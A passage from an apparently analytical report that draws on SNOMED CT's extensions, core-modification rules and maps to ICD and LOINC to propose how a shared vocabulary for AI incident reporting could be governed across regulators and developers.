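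All 40 old reports can still be counted as unauthorised access, whichever meaning the reporter had in mind. From the links alone, an analyst knows only that between 0 and 40 of them involved copying. Suppose the editor rereads the reports and finds that 25 describe copying, nine describe only access and six are unclear. The number of copying cases in 2028 was then between 25 and 31.

In 2029, developers report 50 cases of access, a quarter more than in 2028, and 30 of them involved copying. The 2028 figure for copying is between 25 and 31, so copying may have risen or fallen. A chart should therefore show a range for 2028 and a single figure for 2029. The range is this narrow only because the owner kept the full text of the reports as well as the codes.

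The new wording may partly explain even the rise in access. A developer that took "theft" literally in 2028 wouldn't have reported a break-in in which nothing was copied, and links between concepts can't recover unreported cases. The owner could ask a few developers to search their 2028 security logs for such cases and estimate how many are missing.

### Terms that age and trends that break

If editors revised an AI vocabulary's categories whenever the technology changed, the vocabulary would stay current, but nobody could compare one year with the next. Sidhu and colleagues list this conflict as an open problem. SNOMED CT's methods would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

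Editors can leave the technology out of a concept's name and record it as an attribute. For example, the concept for an AI agent that follows an instruction hidden in a document could apply to any kind of model, with the architecture recorded in a separate field. When developers invent a new architecture, editors add one value to that field, and incidents continue to be counted under the same concept.

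The term "model weights" may become outdated. If future systems depended heavily on a separate store of memories for their abilities, thieves might take that instead of the weights. Editors could then create a broader concept for the theft of an AI system's essential parts, and put the theft of weights and the theft of memories under it. The existing count of weight thefts would continue, and the total for the broader concept would include both kinds of theft.

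Leftover categories such as "other" are especially hard to interpret later, because their meaning depends on which categories existed in the year they were used. SNOMED CT's editors now retire concepts with names such as "not elsewhere classified" and usually link them to the parent concept. An AI vocabulary could omit such categories from the start. Reporters with nothing more specific to record could use a general code such as "security breach of an AI system", which remains accurate when editors add narrower terms.

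Concepts that depend on the law can also date quickly, and they may apply in one member country but not in another. In 2022 SNOMED International retired its concepts for "legal" and "illegal" abortion because they broke editorial policy, and replaced them with concepts that apply regardless of legal status. An AI vocabulary should avoid a concept such as "reportable incident" because reporting laws can also differ between countries and change.

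Some details aren't worth a concept. The 140 subtypes of the SARS virus became clutter once the outbreak was over, and SNOMED International's editors have not added subtypes for the COVID-19 virus. Names of model versions and of tricks for getting around safeguards would probably become clutter too. Reporters could write them in a text field, and editors could create a concept for any trick that stayed in use for several years.

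Even with these choices, some revisions would be unavoidable, so the owner would also need to control when they happen. New names and new narrow concepts have little effect on trends, so the owner could release them monthly. It could hold splits like the one for stolen weights for a single release each January, so that each annual total would use one version.

Even harmless additions can affect the figures. SNOMED International's *Versioning* warns analysts that the lists people chose codes from may have changed since they made a record. If a new term appears on a reporting form in January, its count will rise from zero whether or not the events are new. When the owner splits a common term, it could have people code a sample of the previous year's reports under both versions. Analysts could then estimate how much of any jump came from the vocabulary rather than from AI systems.

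## National extensions and the limits on changing the core

A country that needs a term SNOMED International hasn't published can create it in a national extension. Some of these terms fill a gap until SNOMED International adds them to the core. Others, such as the name of a medicine pack sold only in Britain, will never be useful anywhere else. Regions and professions can have extensions too. SNOMED International's *Systematic reviews of SNOMED extensions* describes a 2022 analysis of 25 extensions, including those for Alberta, Nebraska and veterinary medicine.

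### How a country builds its edition

The country's member first asks SNOMED International (legally named IHTSDO) for a namespace identifier. Under its Articles, only SNOMED International can issue these identifiers, and it may not unreasonably refuse one to a member or an affiliate.

The country then sets up one or more modules and assigns everything it creates to one of them. An extension can't work without the core, so the country must list which other modules, and which versions of them, each module depends on. Suppose a country publishes an extension on 1 October, built on the International Edition of 1 August. It adds a row to a file, naming both modules and both dates. If a hospital mistakenly combined the extension with the June edition, some local concepts might have parents missing from that edition, and software could use the row to detect the mismatch. SNOMED International requires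 new rows with every release of an extension. The Articles also require each country to state the version and date of the International Edition wherever it distributes its own edition.

Every local concept must sit somewhere below a core concept. A search for the core concept therefore also finds the local concepts beneath it, so a researcher doesn't need to know which country created them.

The National Library of Medicine's *About the US Edition of SNOMED CT* describes the edition as the International Release plus an extension of concepts, descriptions and relationships specific to the US. The Library publishes the two in one package.

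Britain divides its content more finely, mainly because of medicines. *Real-World Applicability of Multiple International Terminology Systems in Oncology* reports that its drug extension contains the NHS dictionary of medicines and devices, which covers brand names, packaging and reimbursement. NHS England publishes the drug extension separately from its clinical edition. SNOMED International's *Extensions* explains that separate modules let Britain offer editions with and without drugs. A system that only records diagnoses does not need the drug codes.

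### The dispute over changing the core

The Articles give SNOMED International the sole right to modify the core. A member may convert the core to another file format, but must also supply the original format.

A member owns the extension it writes, but it must transfer its rights in any part that SNOMED International asks for, and that part then joins the core. The member must also be able to make software vendors hand over anything they have built on the national extension. These rules apply to extensions built to SNOMED International's standards, and they prevent one country or company from withholding a useful term from everyone else.

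The Articles define modifying as including alteration and deletion, which leaves it unclear whether adding to the core also counts. The affiliate licence contains a similar ban. In a 2016 discussion paper submitted by Australia's release centre, the people who manage national content asked SNOMED International what the ban allowed.

The discussion paper identified two readings of the limits on changing the core. On the looser reading, a country may not overwrite or omit any row in SNOMED International's files, but it may add its own. On the stricter reading, it also may not add a row that replaces a core concept's details within the national edition, or give a core concept a new relationship. The paper called the stricter reading impractical and argued that it prevented good editing.

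Suppose the core had a concept for influenza pneumonia directly under pneumonia, but none for viral pneumonia. A country adds viral pneumonia and fully defines it. The classifier then moves influenza pneumonia under the new concept, giving it a new parent in that country's edition even though nobody edited it. On the stricter reading, the country has broken the rule by filling a gap and running the standard software.

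The paper listed seven things national editors wanted to do. SNOMED International answered each one in a document it has since marked obsolete. SNOMED International's *2016 Extension Management Proposal* (2016) shows that the organization presented its response to the content managers in London in April 2017. The table compares those answers with SNOMED International's current extension guide.

| What national editors wanted to do | First answer | Current guide |
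|---|---|---|
| Create new concepts | Yes, but a concept may sit above a core concept only on certain conditions | Yes, but avoid placing one above a core concept without a clinical reason |
| Fully define the concepts they create | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes |
| Run the classifier on their extension | Yes, but keep the core's parent links even if they become redundant | Yes, and they may retire a core link that becomes redundant |
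| Give a core concept a new parent | No; ask SNOMED International to do it | Discouraged, but allowed for a clinical need or to correct a clinical problem |
| Retire redundant parent links in the core | No, if SNOMED International's editors had stated the link by hand | Only if classification makes the link redundant, or temporarily to correct an error |
| Add attributes to primitive core concepts | Yes, if they follow the usual rules and submit the additions for the core | Discouraged, but allowed for a clinical need or to correct a clinical problem |
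| Retire core content they consider inappropriate | No; hide it instead | Generally no; hide it instead, though they may correct an error temporarily |

A country that added a concept like viral pneumonia had to meet conditions meant to keep searches consistent. Any concept that fell under another in the International Edition had to stay under it in the national edition, so influenza pneumonia would still count as pneumonia. The classifier could place a core concept under the new one, but the country couldn't do so by hand. The country also had to offer the new concept to SNOMED International as soon as possible.

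SNOMED International refused to let countries add parents to core concepts because a missing parent was usually a fault in the core, which it preferred to correct for every country at once. It promised to treat requests for these corrections as high priority. It also refused to let countries retire core content, because whether a concept is inappropriate often depends on the country and because the core would no longer be the same everywhere.

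A country could instead hide the unwanted concepts by publishing a reference set, which is a list of concepts to include or exclude. Software can use the list to stop offering a concept to doctors. The concept stays active, so the country can still read it in records from abroad.

SNOMED International's editorial advisers discussed the first answer at length in London that spring and chose the looser reading instead. *SNOMED International response to "Discussion paper"* (Case, 2017) set out the revised policy, which was final in December. The policy let countries add rows in their own modules even if this moved core concepts in the national hierarchy. In return, anyone had to be able to extract the original International Edition from the national one without converting any data. The country also couldn't present the altered hierarchy as SNOMED International's work and had to include a disclaimer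 about the differences.

Countries still couldn't do three things. They couldn't change the core's lists of preferred British and American terms, though they could make a list for another dialect. They couldn't place a concept in two of the main hierarchies, for example as both a finding and a procedure. And they couldn't create a concept that was already in the core.

The content managers had therefore won most of the argument. SNOMED International still has the sole right to modify the core, but the Articles let it permit others to do so, and its policy now in effect gives that permission. A country may not alter a row that SNOMED International has published, but it may publish a later row that takes precedence in its own edition.

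SNOMED International now discourages countries from using this freedom much. Under its *Modify Concept in an Extension*, a country may issue its own version of a core concept only for a legitimate clinical need or to correct a clinical problem, and should explain the change to SNOMED International. Its *Inactivate Relationship in an Extension* lets a country switch off a faulty core relationship that would cause errors in its edition, but only as a temporary repair. *Inactivate Concept in an Extension* requires the country to reconcile such a repair with the corrected core in its next release.

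The warnings are justified, because an override can change search results without changing any patient's record. Suppose the country with the new concept for viral pneumonia placed it under both pneumonia and contagious disease, but the core did not list influenza pneumonia under contagious disease. Influenza pneumonia would then be a contagious disease only in that country's edition. Researchers there and abroad could run the same search on the same records and get different totals. SNOMED International's *Add Concept in an Extension* recommends classifying the core with and without the extension and comparing the two hierarchies. If they differ in this way, the country must report the difference to SNOMED International.

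### When countries revive retired concepts

Countries have also kept using concepts after SNOMED International retired them from the core. SNOMED International's *Management of Inactivated International Concepts within an Extension* gives the example of a large group of "on examination" concepts retired in January 2021. They came from Britain's older vocabulary, and British general practitioners used them heavily. Britain reactivated them all in its own extension to avoid disrupting doctors' work. It has since been reviewing them and has retired some.

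The same year, the veterinary extension took over more than 2,000 animal breed concepts that SNOMED International had retired from the core, including the Labrador retriever and the Angora goat. This seems a sensible use of an extension, since vets need breed concepts that most hospitals don't.

Reviving a concept is riskier when its meaning is uncertain. SNOMED International retired "ligation of major artery of extremity" in 2023 because "major" had no clear definition. If two countries revived the concept but counted different arteries as major, they would exchange records with the same number but different meanings. SNOMED International therefore tells countries never to revive an ambiguous concept. They may revive some concepts that it retired as outdated or against editorial policy, but shouldn't use these in records that cross borders.

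### Moving local terms into the core

If a local concept proves useful elsewhere, SNOMED International can promote it to the core. SNOMED International's *Promotion and Demotion* explains that the concept keeps its number and meaning, while the organization takes over its maintenance. Hospitals that already use the concept don't have to change their records. The country must not mark its own copy as inactive, because its users would then think the concept itself was no longer valid.

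The number also keeps the namespace identifier of the organisation that created it, so it shows where a concept came from but not who maintains it now. Kavanagh (2019), in *SNOMED Extensions*, an online discussion, asked why British data contained two codes from unfamiliar extensions. One, 71441000119104, identified a concept that had moved into the core. The other, 1572871000006117, identified a description from the private extension of EMIS, a medical software company, and Kavanagh's terminology software didn't recognise it. A code from a private extension is of little use to a recipient without that extension.

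A country can use a term locally while it waits for the term to be promoted to the core, and SNOMED International's *Interim Content Additions* asks the country to mention the local copy in its request. *Global Promotion of Content*, an undated SNOMED International planning paper, assumes that countries create much of their content locally because they expect the core to take too long. It also states that SNOMED International can't write everything that members and others request, and that its staff couldn't review everything if countries promoted too much. Countries already offer more than SNOMED International can easily handle, so the right to demand a country's content matters less in practice than the Articles suggest.

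Promotion was particularly awkward when one country wanted a term from another's extension. SNOMED International acknowledged in *National content identified by a second country as useful* (2019) that there was no formal process for this, and asked national content managers how it should work. It added a section on such requests to its *Customer Guidance for Requesting Changes to SNOMED CT* in October 2019, according to that document's revision history.

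A country that wants a US term added to the core currently sends a spreadsheet to the US release centre, with evidence that the term would be useful internationally. SNOMED International's *U.S. Extension Content Promotion Request* limits each spreadsheet to 50 concepts. The US centre handles batches of 20 or fewer itself and forwards larger ones to SNOMED International. Requests may take longer around January and July, when the US prepares its own releases. A country that needs the term sooner could instead get a licence from the US to copy the content into its own extension, as the Articles allow, but the core would still lack the term.

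### When two extensions contain the same term

Countries that work separately sometimes create the same concept under different numbers. If SNOMED International promotes one version, the other country has to retire its own and link it to the promoted one. The planning paper describes this as a minor burden for the national centres. The burden is much larger for hospitals and software companies that have old data under the retired number or have mapped it to other codes. They have to convert those records or include both numbers in every search.

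The planning paper plays down the problem by citing an earlier study that found surprisingly little overlap among three large extensions, but it doesn't name the study or give a figure. The study may be SNOMED International's *Results of Analysis of SNOMED CT Extensions*, which looked for duplicates across national extensions, including those of Britain, Australia and Denmark. That analysis compared the terms within each hierarchy, so it could have missed a duplicate if one country had written "heart attack" and the other "myocardial infarction". The true overlap may therefore be larger than the analysis found.

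SNOMED International's *Medication Substances Project 2025/2026* later found a fair number of duplicates among the substances used to define medicines. Nine countries supplied their local substance concepts in 2025, and 80 concepts appeared in more than one submission. Thirty of these duplicated concepts already in the core, and nearly 50 duplicated one another. Countries tend to use the same drug ingredients, which are a small part of most vocabularies, so this result is consistent with the earlier finding.

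The project chose the number with the earliest date. That rule is quick to apply and doesn't favour large countries, but it isn't based on how many records have to change. If a small country had created a concept in 2018 and used it in 500 records, and a large one had created the same concept in 2019 and used it in five million, the large country would have to convert its data. A rule based on use would save work overall, but small countries would nearly always have to convert their data.

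### Errors in Canada's additions

SNOMED International could accept more local content if that content needed less correction. The planning paper estimates that most of the SNOMED International editors' work on promoted concepts would disappear if countries made their concepts follow the editorial rules before submission. The editors could then concentrate on whether a concept made clinical sense.

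An audit of Canada's extension suggests that countries find this difficult. Lee and colleagues selected 58 computed tomography (CT) scan concepts from the May 2025 edition and checked them, along with 174 descriptions and 495 relationships. They found at least one potential problem in 38 concepts, about two-thirds. As mentioned earlier, 28 concepts had the wrong definition status. In addition, 27 descriptions were incomplete and 15 were inconsistent with those of similar concepts. Nine concepts lacked a parent they should have had, and 11 lacked an attribute.

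One of the faulty concepts was a scan of the chest, abdomen, pelvis and cervical spine with contrast, a substance that makes tissues easier to see. Editors had recorded the contrast in only one of the definition's four groups of attributes. They had also filed the concept under a general scan of the abdomen, pelvis and spine, although a closer parent concept existed for scans of those areas with contrast, so a search under the closer parent would miss it.

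One of the audit's three researchers looked for the problems alone, and the other two only classified ten of them. The audit covered a single kind of scan in one country and didn't check comparable concepts in the core. Earlier audits also found high error rates in complicated parts of the core, so Canada's editors may be no worse than SNOMED International's. But anyone planning an AI vocabulary should expect local additions to need review before others rely on them.

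### One stolen model under two laws

AI laws could be layered on shared terms in much the same way. In an example that continues the invented vocabulary for stolen model weights, intruders copy a frontier model's weights in March 2030. The developer is subject to California's SB 53 and has signed the EU's code of practice. It records the core concept 1040005, unauthorised copying of model weights, and notes that it knows of no harm.

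California and the EU each maintain an extension containing their own reporting rules. In June, investigators establish that the thieves used the model in an attack that injured someone, and the developer updates the harm field.

| Layer | What it contains | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core | The event and, in a separate field, the harm | Copying of weights; no known harm | Copying of weights; bodily injury |
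| EU extension | Code signatories report such a breach within five days, whether or not it causes harm | Report due | Already reported |
| California extension | Developers report such a breach if it results in death or bodily injury | No report due | Report due |

The developer uses the same core code throughout, and neither authority has to change what the code means. If California decided to require reports of thefts that hurt nobody, it would revise the rule in its extension. Old records would keep their codes, and analysts elsewhere wouldn't have to do anything.

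Modules could also save work within the US. New York and Illinois use California's definition of a critical safety incident, so a single US module could contain it. Each state could then have a small module that depended on the US module and added only local details, such as where to send a report. If all three states amended the definition together, the editors would update one module instead of three.

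California's safer course would be to create a narrower local concept, "copying of model weights resulting in death or bodily injury", and file it under both the core concept for copying weights and its legal term, "critical safety incident". The core concept would then keep the same parents everywhere. If California instead made the legal term a parent of the core concept, every theft in its edition would count as a critical safety incident, including the harmless ones that the law leaves out. SNOMED International originally refused to allow new parents of this kind.

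This arrangement can handle differences in how much harm the law requires before a report is due, who has to report, how quickly and to whom. It can also handle local names and translations.

National extensions can't settle disputes over what terms such as "deception" and "loss of control" mean. California and the EU could each define a disputed term in its own extension, under a broad core concept such as "AI system acts outside its authorised limits". Their records would then be accurate, but an analyst could combine them only at the level of the core concept. That is still better than both using one code with different meanings, which could happen if two countries revived an ambiguous SNOMED CT concept.

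Causes raise a similar problem. In the example, the duty to report under California law depends on whether the theft resulted in the injury. A developer could use the vocabulary to record the link as suspected or confirmed, but that wouldn't establish how much evidence the law requires. The developer and the state might disagree about that for months.

An extension also cannot recover events that nobody had to report. Suppose that in one year developers report two thefts to California and 20 to the EU, two of which led to injuries. An analyst could not conclude from this that thefts were ten times as common in Europe. The analyst could compare the thefts that caused injury, but the other 18 European cases would have no Californian counterpart, even though everyone used the same codes. Only a change in the law or voluntary reporting would fill that gap.

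Developers would probably want their own extensions for failures that they see in testing and haven't yet discussed with anyone else. SNOMED International gives namespace identifiers to software companies, and the same practice would suit developers. But a regulator who received an unexplained private code would be in Kavanagh's position with the code from EMIS. Developers should therefore have to publish the definition of any private term they use in a report, or at least give it to the regulator, and include the nearest core concept.

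AI developers might resist a rule like SNOMED International's that made them hand over local content on request. The rule would be easier to accept if it covered only names and definitions, not the incident records, which may contain trade secrets or details useful to attackers. The owner of the shared vocabulary would also need enough editors to process the submissions. Otherwise, several developers could spend months using different terms for a new kind of failure, and all but one would have to convert their records later.

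The owner would have to decide how far regulators could override the core. A complete ban would probably fail, as it did in medicine, because a regulator that found a serious error couldn't always wait for the next release. But a government might want an override to narrow a definition and protect a domestic company. The owner could let regulators add narrower terms freely but override a core definition only in their own edition, with a public explanation and an end date. If the owner hadn't adopted the change by that date, the core definition would apply again.

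## Mapping to other standards

A country that uses SNOMED CT in its hospitals still needs other coding systems. It has to report deaths and illnesses to the World Health Organization (WHO) in ICD codes, and its laboratories may send results in LOINC, an American set of codes for tests and measurements. SNOMED International has mostly linked SNOMED CT to these systems instead of trying to replace them. Governments and laboratories had already built a great deal around the other systems, which also work better for some jobs.

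### How much one terminology can cover

In *Real-World Applicability of Multiple International Terminology Systems in Oncology*, researchers at South Korea's National Cancer Center tested SNOMED CT's coverage on 3,472 terms from the records of patients with six kinds of cancer. They called a match exact if the meaning was the same and broad if the SNOMED CT concept was more general. They counted a narrower concept as a failure because using it could distort what the doctor had recorded.

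| Type of term | Exact | Broad | Narrower or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Laboratory test | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Diagnosis | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Main complaint | 97.1% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Surgery or other procedure | 89.3% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Radiation therapy | 59.3% | 40.7% | 0% |
| Imaging test | 56.7% | 43.3% | 0% |

The study reports a mapping rate of at least 98.3% for every type of term, but this includes broad matches. Over 40% of the imaging and radiation terms lost detail, such as whether a patient was standing or lying down for a scan. The perfect score for medicines is also generous, since the researchers didn't count a missing brand name as a loss of detail.

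For many of the exact matches, coders had to combine several concepts into one expression, which is called postcoordination. For laboratory tests, only about a fifth of the exact matches used a single ready-made concept, whereas LOINC had a code for every test. RxNorm, a specialised American drug terminology, had no code for 1.2% of the medicines because it lacks some drugs approved only in certain other countries.

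The researchers recommend using specialised systems alongside SNOMED CT, and their figures support this. Their figures on disagreement are less convincing. Two colleagues reviewed each match and disputed at most 1.3% of matches for any type of term, but they could see the first person's answer, and accepting a reasonable answer is easier than arriving at the same one independently.

### From a diagnosis to an ICD-10 code

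SNOMED International developed its map to ICD-10 with WHO and has included it in the International Edition since January 2013. Bronchitis (concept 32398004) illustrates the procedure in SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT to ICD-10 Map Specification*.

A mapping specialist starts with the concept's fully specified name and relationships and assumes nothing else. If the name and relationships conflict, the specialist marks the concept as ambiguous and refers it to SNOMED CT's editors. The concept of bronchitis is clear enough, so the specialist looks it up in ICD-10's alphabetical index, collects the possible codes and checks WHO's rules on what each one includes.

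If a doctor writes only "bronchitis", WHO advises counting it as acute bronchitis (J20.9) in a patient under 15 and as bronchitis not specified as acute or chronic (J40) in anyone older. The specialist writes these as rules in a fixed order, and the hospital's software applies the first rule that fits the patient's age when the illness began.

Other rules depend on sex. ICD-10 has one code for female infertility (N97.9) and another for male infertility (N46), but none for infertility in general. If the record doesn't give the patient's sex, the software returns no code, only a status meaning it can't classify the concept with the available data. Someone then has to look for the missing information.

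Conversion usually loses detail, but it can add detail that nobody recorded. Suppose a doctor records an antidepressant overdose without noting whether it was deliberate. The map gives one code for the poisoning and a second, X41, that marks it as accidental, because WHO tells coders to assume an accident when they don't know the intent. Statistics based on these codes could undercount suicide attempts. A researcher with access to the SNOMED CT record would at least see that the intent was missing.

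As with heart failure and I50.0, nobody can run the map backwards, because the child's J20.9 could have come from "bronchitis" or "acute bronchitis". A reverse map would also have a different aim. *Enriching a primary health care version of ICD-10 using SNOMED CT mapping* points out that Britain's map was designed to find an ICD-10 category for as many SNOMED CT concepts as possible, however detailed. Someone mapping in the other direction would start with each ICD-10 category and look for one or a few equally broad concepts.

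SNOMED International describes the process as semi-automated and expects a professional coder to review the results. Its own guide gives 32398004 as the number for bronchitis in one place and for a primary cancer of the bronchus in another. The check digit can't catch a mistake like this because the number is valid, so people should check names as well as numbers.

### A failed merger with ICD-11

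WHO and SNOMED International once planned a much closer link for ICD-11. *Using Semantic Web technology to support icd-11 textual definitions authoring* describes an agreement from July 2010 that essentially made SNOMED CT the core of ICD's network of defined concepts. *Categorization of allergic disorders* reports that a joint advisory group planned to give both systems a common basis while ICD-11 was being developed. A disease could then have had the same definition in both.

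WHO instead released ICD-11 as a self-contained system with its own network of concepts. WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation*, last updated in December 2025, says that countries don't need SNOMED CT or any other terminology to use ICD-11. SNOMED International (2024) announced that the two organisations were exploring a framework for linking their systems, but more than a year later WHO described the outcome as "still under discussion" and "not guaranteed". WHO lists published links from ICD-11 to MedDRA, which drug regulators use for side effects, and to Orphanet, which covers rare diseases, but none to SNOMED CT.

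SNOMED CT and ICD-11 now compete for some of the same uses, which probably makes it harder for SNOMED International and WHO to agree. ICD-11 can record clinical detail as well as produce statistics, and WHO promotes it as free and accountable to member states. WHO's licence forbids altered versions of ICD-11 and covers any mapping to it, so SNOMED International would need WHO's cooperation to publish an official map.

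SNOMED International keeps updating a map to ICD-10, which WHO stopped maintaining in 2018, though it would still add codes in an emergency such as a pandemic. A classification that barely changes is easy to map to, but it becomes less useful as medicine advances.

Stausberg, Bartkowski and colleagues (2026), in *A case for the introduction of the ICD-11 in Germany*, consider it unfeasible to derive SNOMED CT codes for diagnoses from ICD-11 codes, or the reverse. They also rule out having people code every diagnosis twice, because hospitals don't have the staff and wouldn't accept it. They propose that doctors write each diagnosis once, in ordinary words, and that software using language models assign the codes for every system from that text, with the hospital keeping control of the result. They haven't tested this, but it would avoid the loss of information that occurs when software converts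 one code into another.

### The agreement with LOINC

SNOMED International has made more progress with the Regenstrief Institute, the American research organization that created LOINC in 1994. According to CLP, a laboratory trade magazine, the two became partners in 2013 and agreed in 2022 to create a LOINC extension of SNOMED CT.

LOINC describes a test by six features: the substance or other thing measured, the property, the timing, the sample, the scale and the method. Code 13955-0, for example, is a test for the presence of hepatitis C antibodies in serum or plasma by immunoassay. The joint product, the LOINC Ontology, links such features to SNOMED CT concepts and uses those concepts to define the test. A researcher looking for hepatitis C antibody tests should be able to find this one along with tests that use other methods.

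SNOMED International (2025) announced that the first full release, due that March, would contain more than 35,000 concepts. The next version added about 6,000 more, including broader groupings for doctors to use when ordering tests, according to Regenstrief Institute's *Ontology 2.0 deepens LOINC®-SNOMED collaboration, speeds global lab interoperability* (2025).

Version 2.82 followed in March 2026. Regenstrief Institute's *LOINC® Ontology expands laboratory content, strengthens global interoperability* (2026) reports that this version extended coverage of blood clotting tests and tests of whether antibiotics work against an infection. Editors also removed duplicates and moved details of the test method out of the field for the substance measured. Linking two systems probably helps expose such faults, because editors have to decide exactly what each field means.

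The LOINC agreement may have succeeded partly because Regenstrief didn't have to give up control. SNOMED International's *Traceability matrix* (2025) records that the intellectual property had to remain entirely with Regenstrief, so staff removed SNOMED International's copyright statements from the release. SNOMED International also had less content of its own to protect, since SNOMED CT had few ready-made concepts for the laboratory tests in the Korean study. For diagnoses, both WHO and SNOMED International have a full set to protect.

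### Keeping the maps current

A map between two standards needs revision whenever either one changes. SNOMED International updates its ICD-10 map with every monthly release, but countries that have modified ICD-10 need their own maps. The Canadian Institute for Health Information (CIHI) builds Canada's map from the international one and updates it each January and July, according to its *SNOMED CT to ICD-10-CA Map Refset Implementation Guide*. SNOMED International's *Mapping SNOMED CT to ICD-10-CM Technical Specifications* (2025) covers a separate map for the American version.

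Regenstrief plans to update the LOINC Ontology twice a year, shortly after LOINC itself, and now gives both the same version number so users can tell whether their copies match. Regenstrief Institute's *LOINC® version 2.83 enhances global health data exchange* (2026) announced about 2,300 new drug, toxicology and microbiology concepts in August. Because the ontology is released after LOINC, a laboratory that adopted these concepts immediately would have had to wait for the next ontology version to link them to SNOMED CT.

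### One standard concept for each meaning

Researchers who pool records from many countries must work with dozens of overlapping vocabularies. Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), a research network with 331 data sources in 34 countries, chooses one concept to represent each meaning. *OHDSI Standardized Vocabularies* (Reich, Ostropolets and colleagues, 2024) calls this the standard concept and describes how the network maps other concepts with the same meaning to it.

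OHDSI chose SNOMED CT's concept 49436004 as its standard for atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat. Two American versions of ICD, Britain's older Read codes, MedDRA and one other vocabulary have their own codes for it, and MedDRA has six. Each data source converts its code to the standard concept but keeps the original in a separate field. A researcher can therefore run one search across the network and still check which code the source used.

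OHDSI takes its standard concepts for most diseases from SNOMED CT, but uses other vocabularies for detailed cancer diagnoses and for drugs. When its team found no public vocabulary that adequately covered medicines sold outside the US, it wrote one. The vocabularies' owners don't have to agree with one another, but some require users to have a licence.

By March 2023 OHDSI had combined 136 vocabularies and mapped about two-thirds of the non-standard codes to standard ones. Codes with no standard equivalent get the value 0, which marks an unknown or undefined fact. Reich and colleagues, who built the system, cite studies that compared converted data with the originals and found minimal effects on the overall conclusions. That is reassuring for large studies, but one wrong mapping could still badly mislead a researcher studying a rare disease.

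AI researchers could copy this approach without waiting for governments to agree. *FLARE-AI* counted 15 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. Converting records directly between any two of them, in both directions, would require maintaining 210 maps (15 × 14). If each system mapped its categories to a shared set of standard concepts, 15 maps would be enough to pool the records.

One of OHDSI's rules would be dangerous in an AI vocabulary, however. OHDSI doesn't allow standard concepts such as "no indigestion", because it takes a missing record to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. A missing record of an AI incident may only mean that nobody looked for one or had to report it.

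### Linking two AI taxonomies

Some organisations have started to link AI frameworks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes maps, which it calls crosswalks, between its AI Risk Management Framework and other standards. IBM has linked risks in its Risk Atlas to those in other taxonomies. Users of these links need to know how close each match is, because entries with the same name can differ in meaning.

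*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews two schemes, among others, that make a good test of mapping. GMF is the taxonomy of technical causes described earlier. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open collection of weaknesses in AI systems, has a scheme that divides risks into security, ethics and performance.

The table maps three GMF categories to AVID. The links are illustrative and are based on each category's name and place in the taxonomy. The labels follow the Korean study, so "narrower" means AVID's category covers less than GMF's.

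| GMF category | Nearest AVID category | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Concept drift (a cause of failure) | Concept drift, under performance | Exact |
| Insufficient training data (a cause of failure) | Insufficient training data, under security | Narrower |
| Identity recognition (a system's goal) | No counterpart | None |

Concept drift means that a pattern the model learned no longer holds, for example because fraudsters have changed their methods. Both taxonomies appear to use the term in this ordinary sense.

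The categories for insufficient training data are easy to link incorrectly because AVID and GMF give them the same name. AVID puts its category under "model bypass", next to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. It therefore seems to cover only cases where gaps in the training data help someone get past a model. A skin cancer detector that fails on dark skin because it was trained on too few examples would fit GMF's category but not AVID's. Software that matched categories by name would record this failure as a security problem.

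Identity recognition has no counterpart in AVID because it describes what a system is for, while AVID's three domains classify what can go wrong. Leaving the entry blank is better than forcing a match, which might lead an analyst to mistake an ordinary use of face recognition for a fault.

Another editor might reasonably disagree with these links. Before publishing such a map, its makers should have two people work on it separately and compare the results, as Vikström, Skånér and colleagues (2007) did for a medical map in *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10*.

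A map is also useless for records that nobody has classified. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most reports in the AI Incident Database have no GMF or CSET labels, so someone would have to classify them from the original reports.

The German proposal would suit AI well for this reason. A language model could read each report and assign categories from both GMF and AVID directly, much as software has already classified incidents by MIT's taxonomies. The makers of a map between the two could also test it against the results. If the model placed many incidents under GMF's "insufficient training data" but outside the AVID category mapped to it, they would know that the names were misleading. People would still need to check a sample, because the names might mislead the model too.

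### When a map is enough

WHO's *ICD-11 2026 Release* (2026) states that mappings "do not redefine meaning". A map works well when two schemes describe the same events at different levels of detail and someone wants only the broader totals. It can also work when a legal category depends on a separately recorded fact.

The invented concept for unauthorised copying of model weights, 1040005, could have a rule like the one for infertility. If the copying resulted in death or bodily injury, the map would assign California's category of critical safety incident. If investigators had established that it injured nobody, the map would assign no category under the clause on weights. If it was not yet known whether anyone had been harmed, the map should return "cannot classify with available data" and leave the decision to a person. Treating unknown harm as no harm would repeat the problem with antidepressant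 overdoses, and developers would have a reason to prefer it.

Maps between capability thresholds would need more caution. For biological weapons, a map could label OpenAI's High level as broader than Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons, because OpenAI's doesn't require the model to help with deploying a weapon. A model that met Anthropic's threshold would probably meet OpenAI's too, but a model could reach OpenAI's High level without meeting Anthropic's threshold.

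Even the two safer inferences depend on assumptions that the label "broader" wouldn't show, because the companies measure help against different baselines. If they disagree about how much help is enough to count, they couldn't settle it with a map and would have to compare the underlying test results.

A map could also hide the dispute over "deception" and "loss of control" if an editor marked terms from two laws as an exact match just because the words were the same.

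Specialists working on SNOMED International's ICD-10 map can mark a SNOMED CT concept, or WHO's guidance on classifying it, as ambiguous and leave the ICD-10 code blank until someone resolves the question. A map between the AI vocabulary and other standards could have a similar status for disputed definitions and list the organisations that disagree. Analysts could then report disputed cases separately instead of including them in a total.

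## Getting people to assign the same code

Two people can use the same vocabulary, read the same words and still record different codes. *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* (Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient described as a "former smoker". One coder chose the concept for an ex-smoker, while the other combined the concepts for "smoker" and "in the past". Both answers make sense, but a search for ex-smokers would find only one of the records. Software couldn't match the two codes because SNOMED CT's definition of an ex-smoker didn't mention time.

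### Correcting for luck

The simplest measure of inter-coder agreement is the percentage of items that people give the same code. This percentage can be high when there are only a few codes, because people will often agree by luck. Researchers therefore usually correct for chance agreement.

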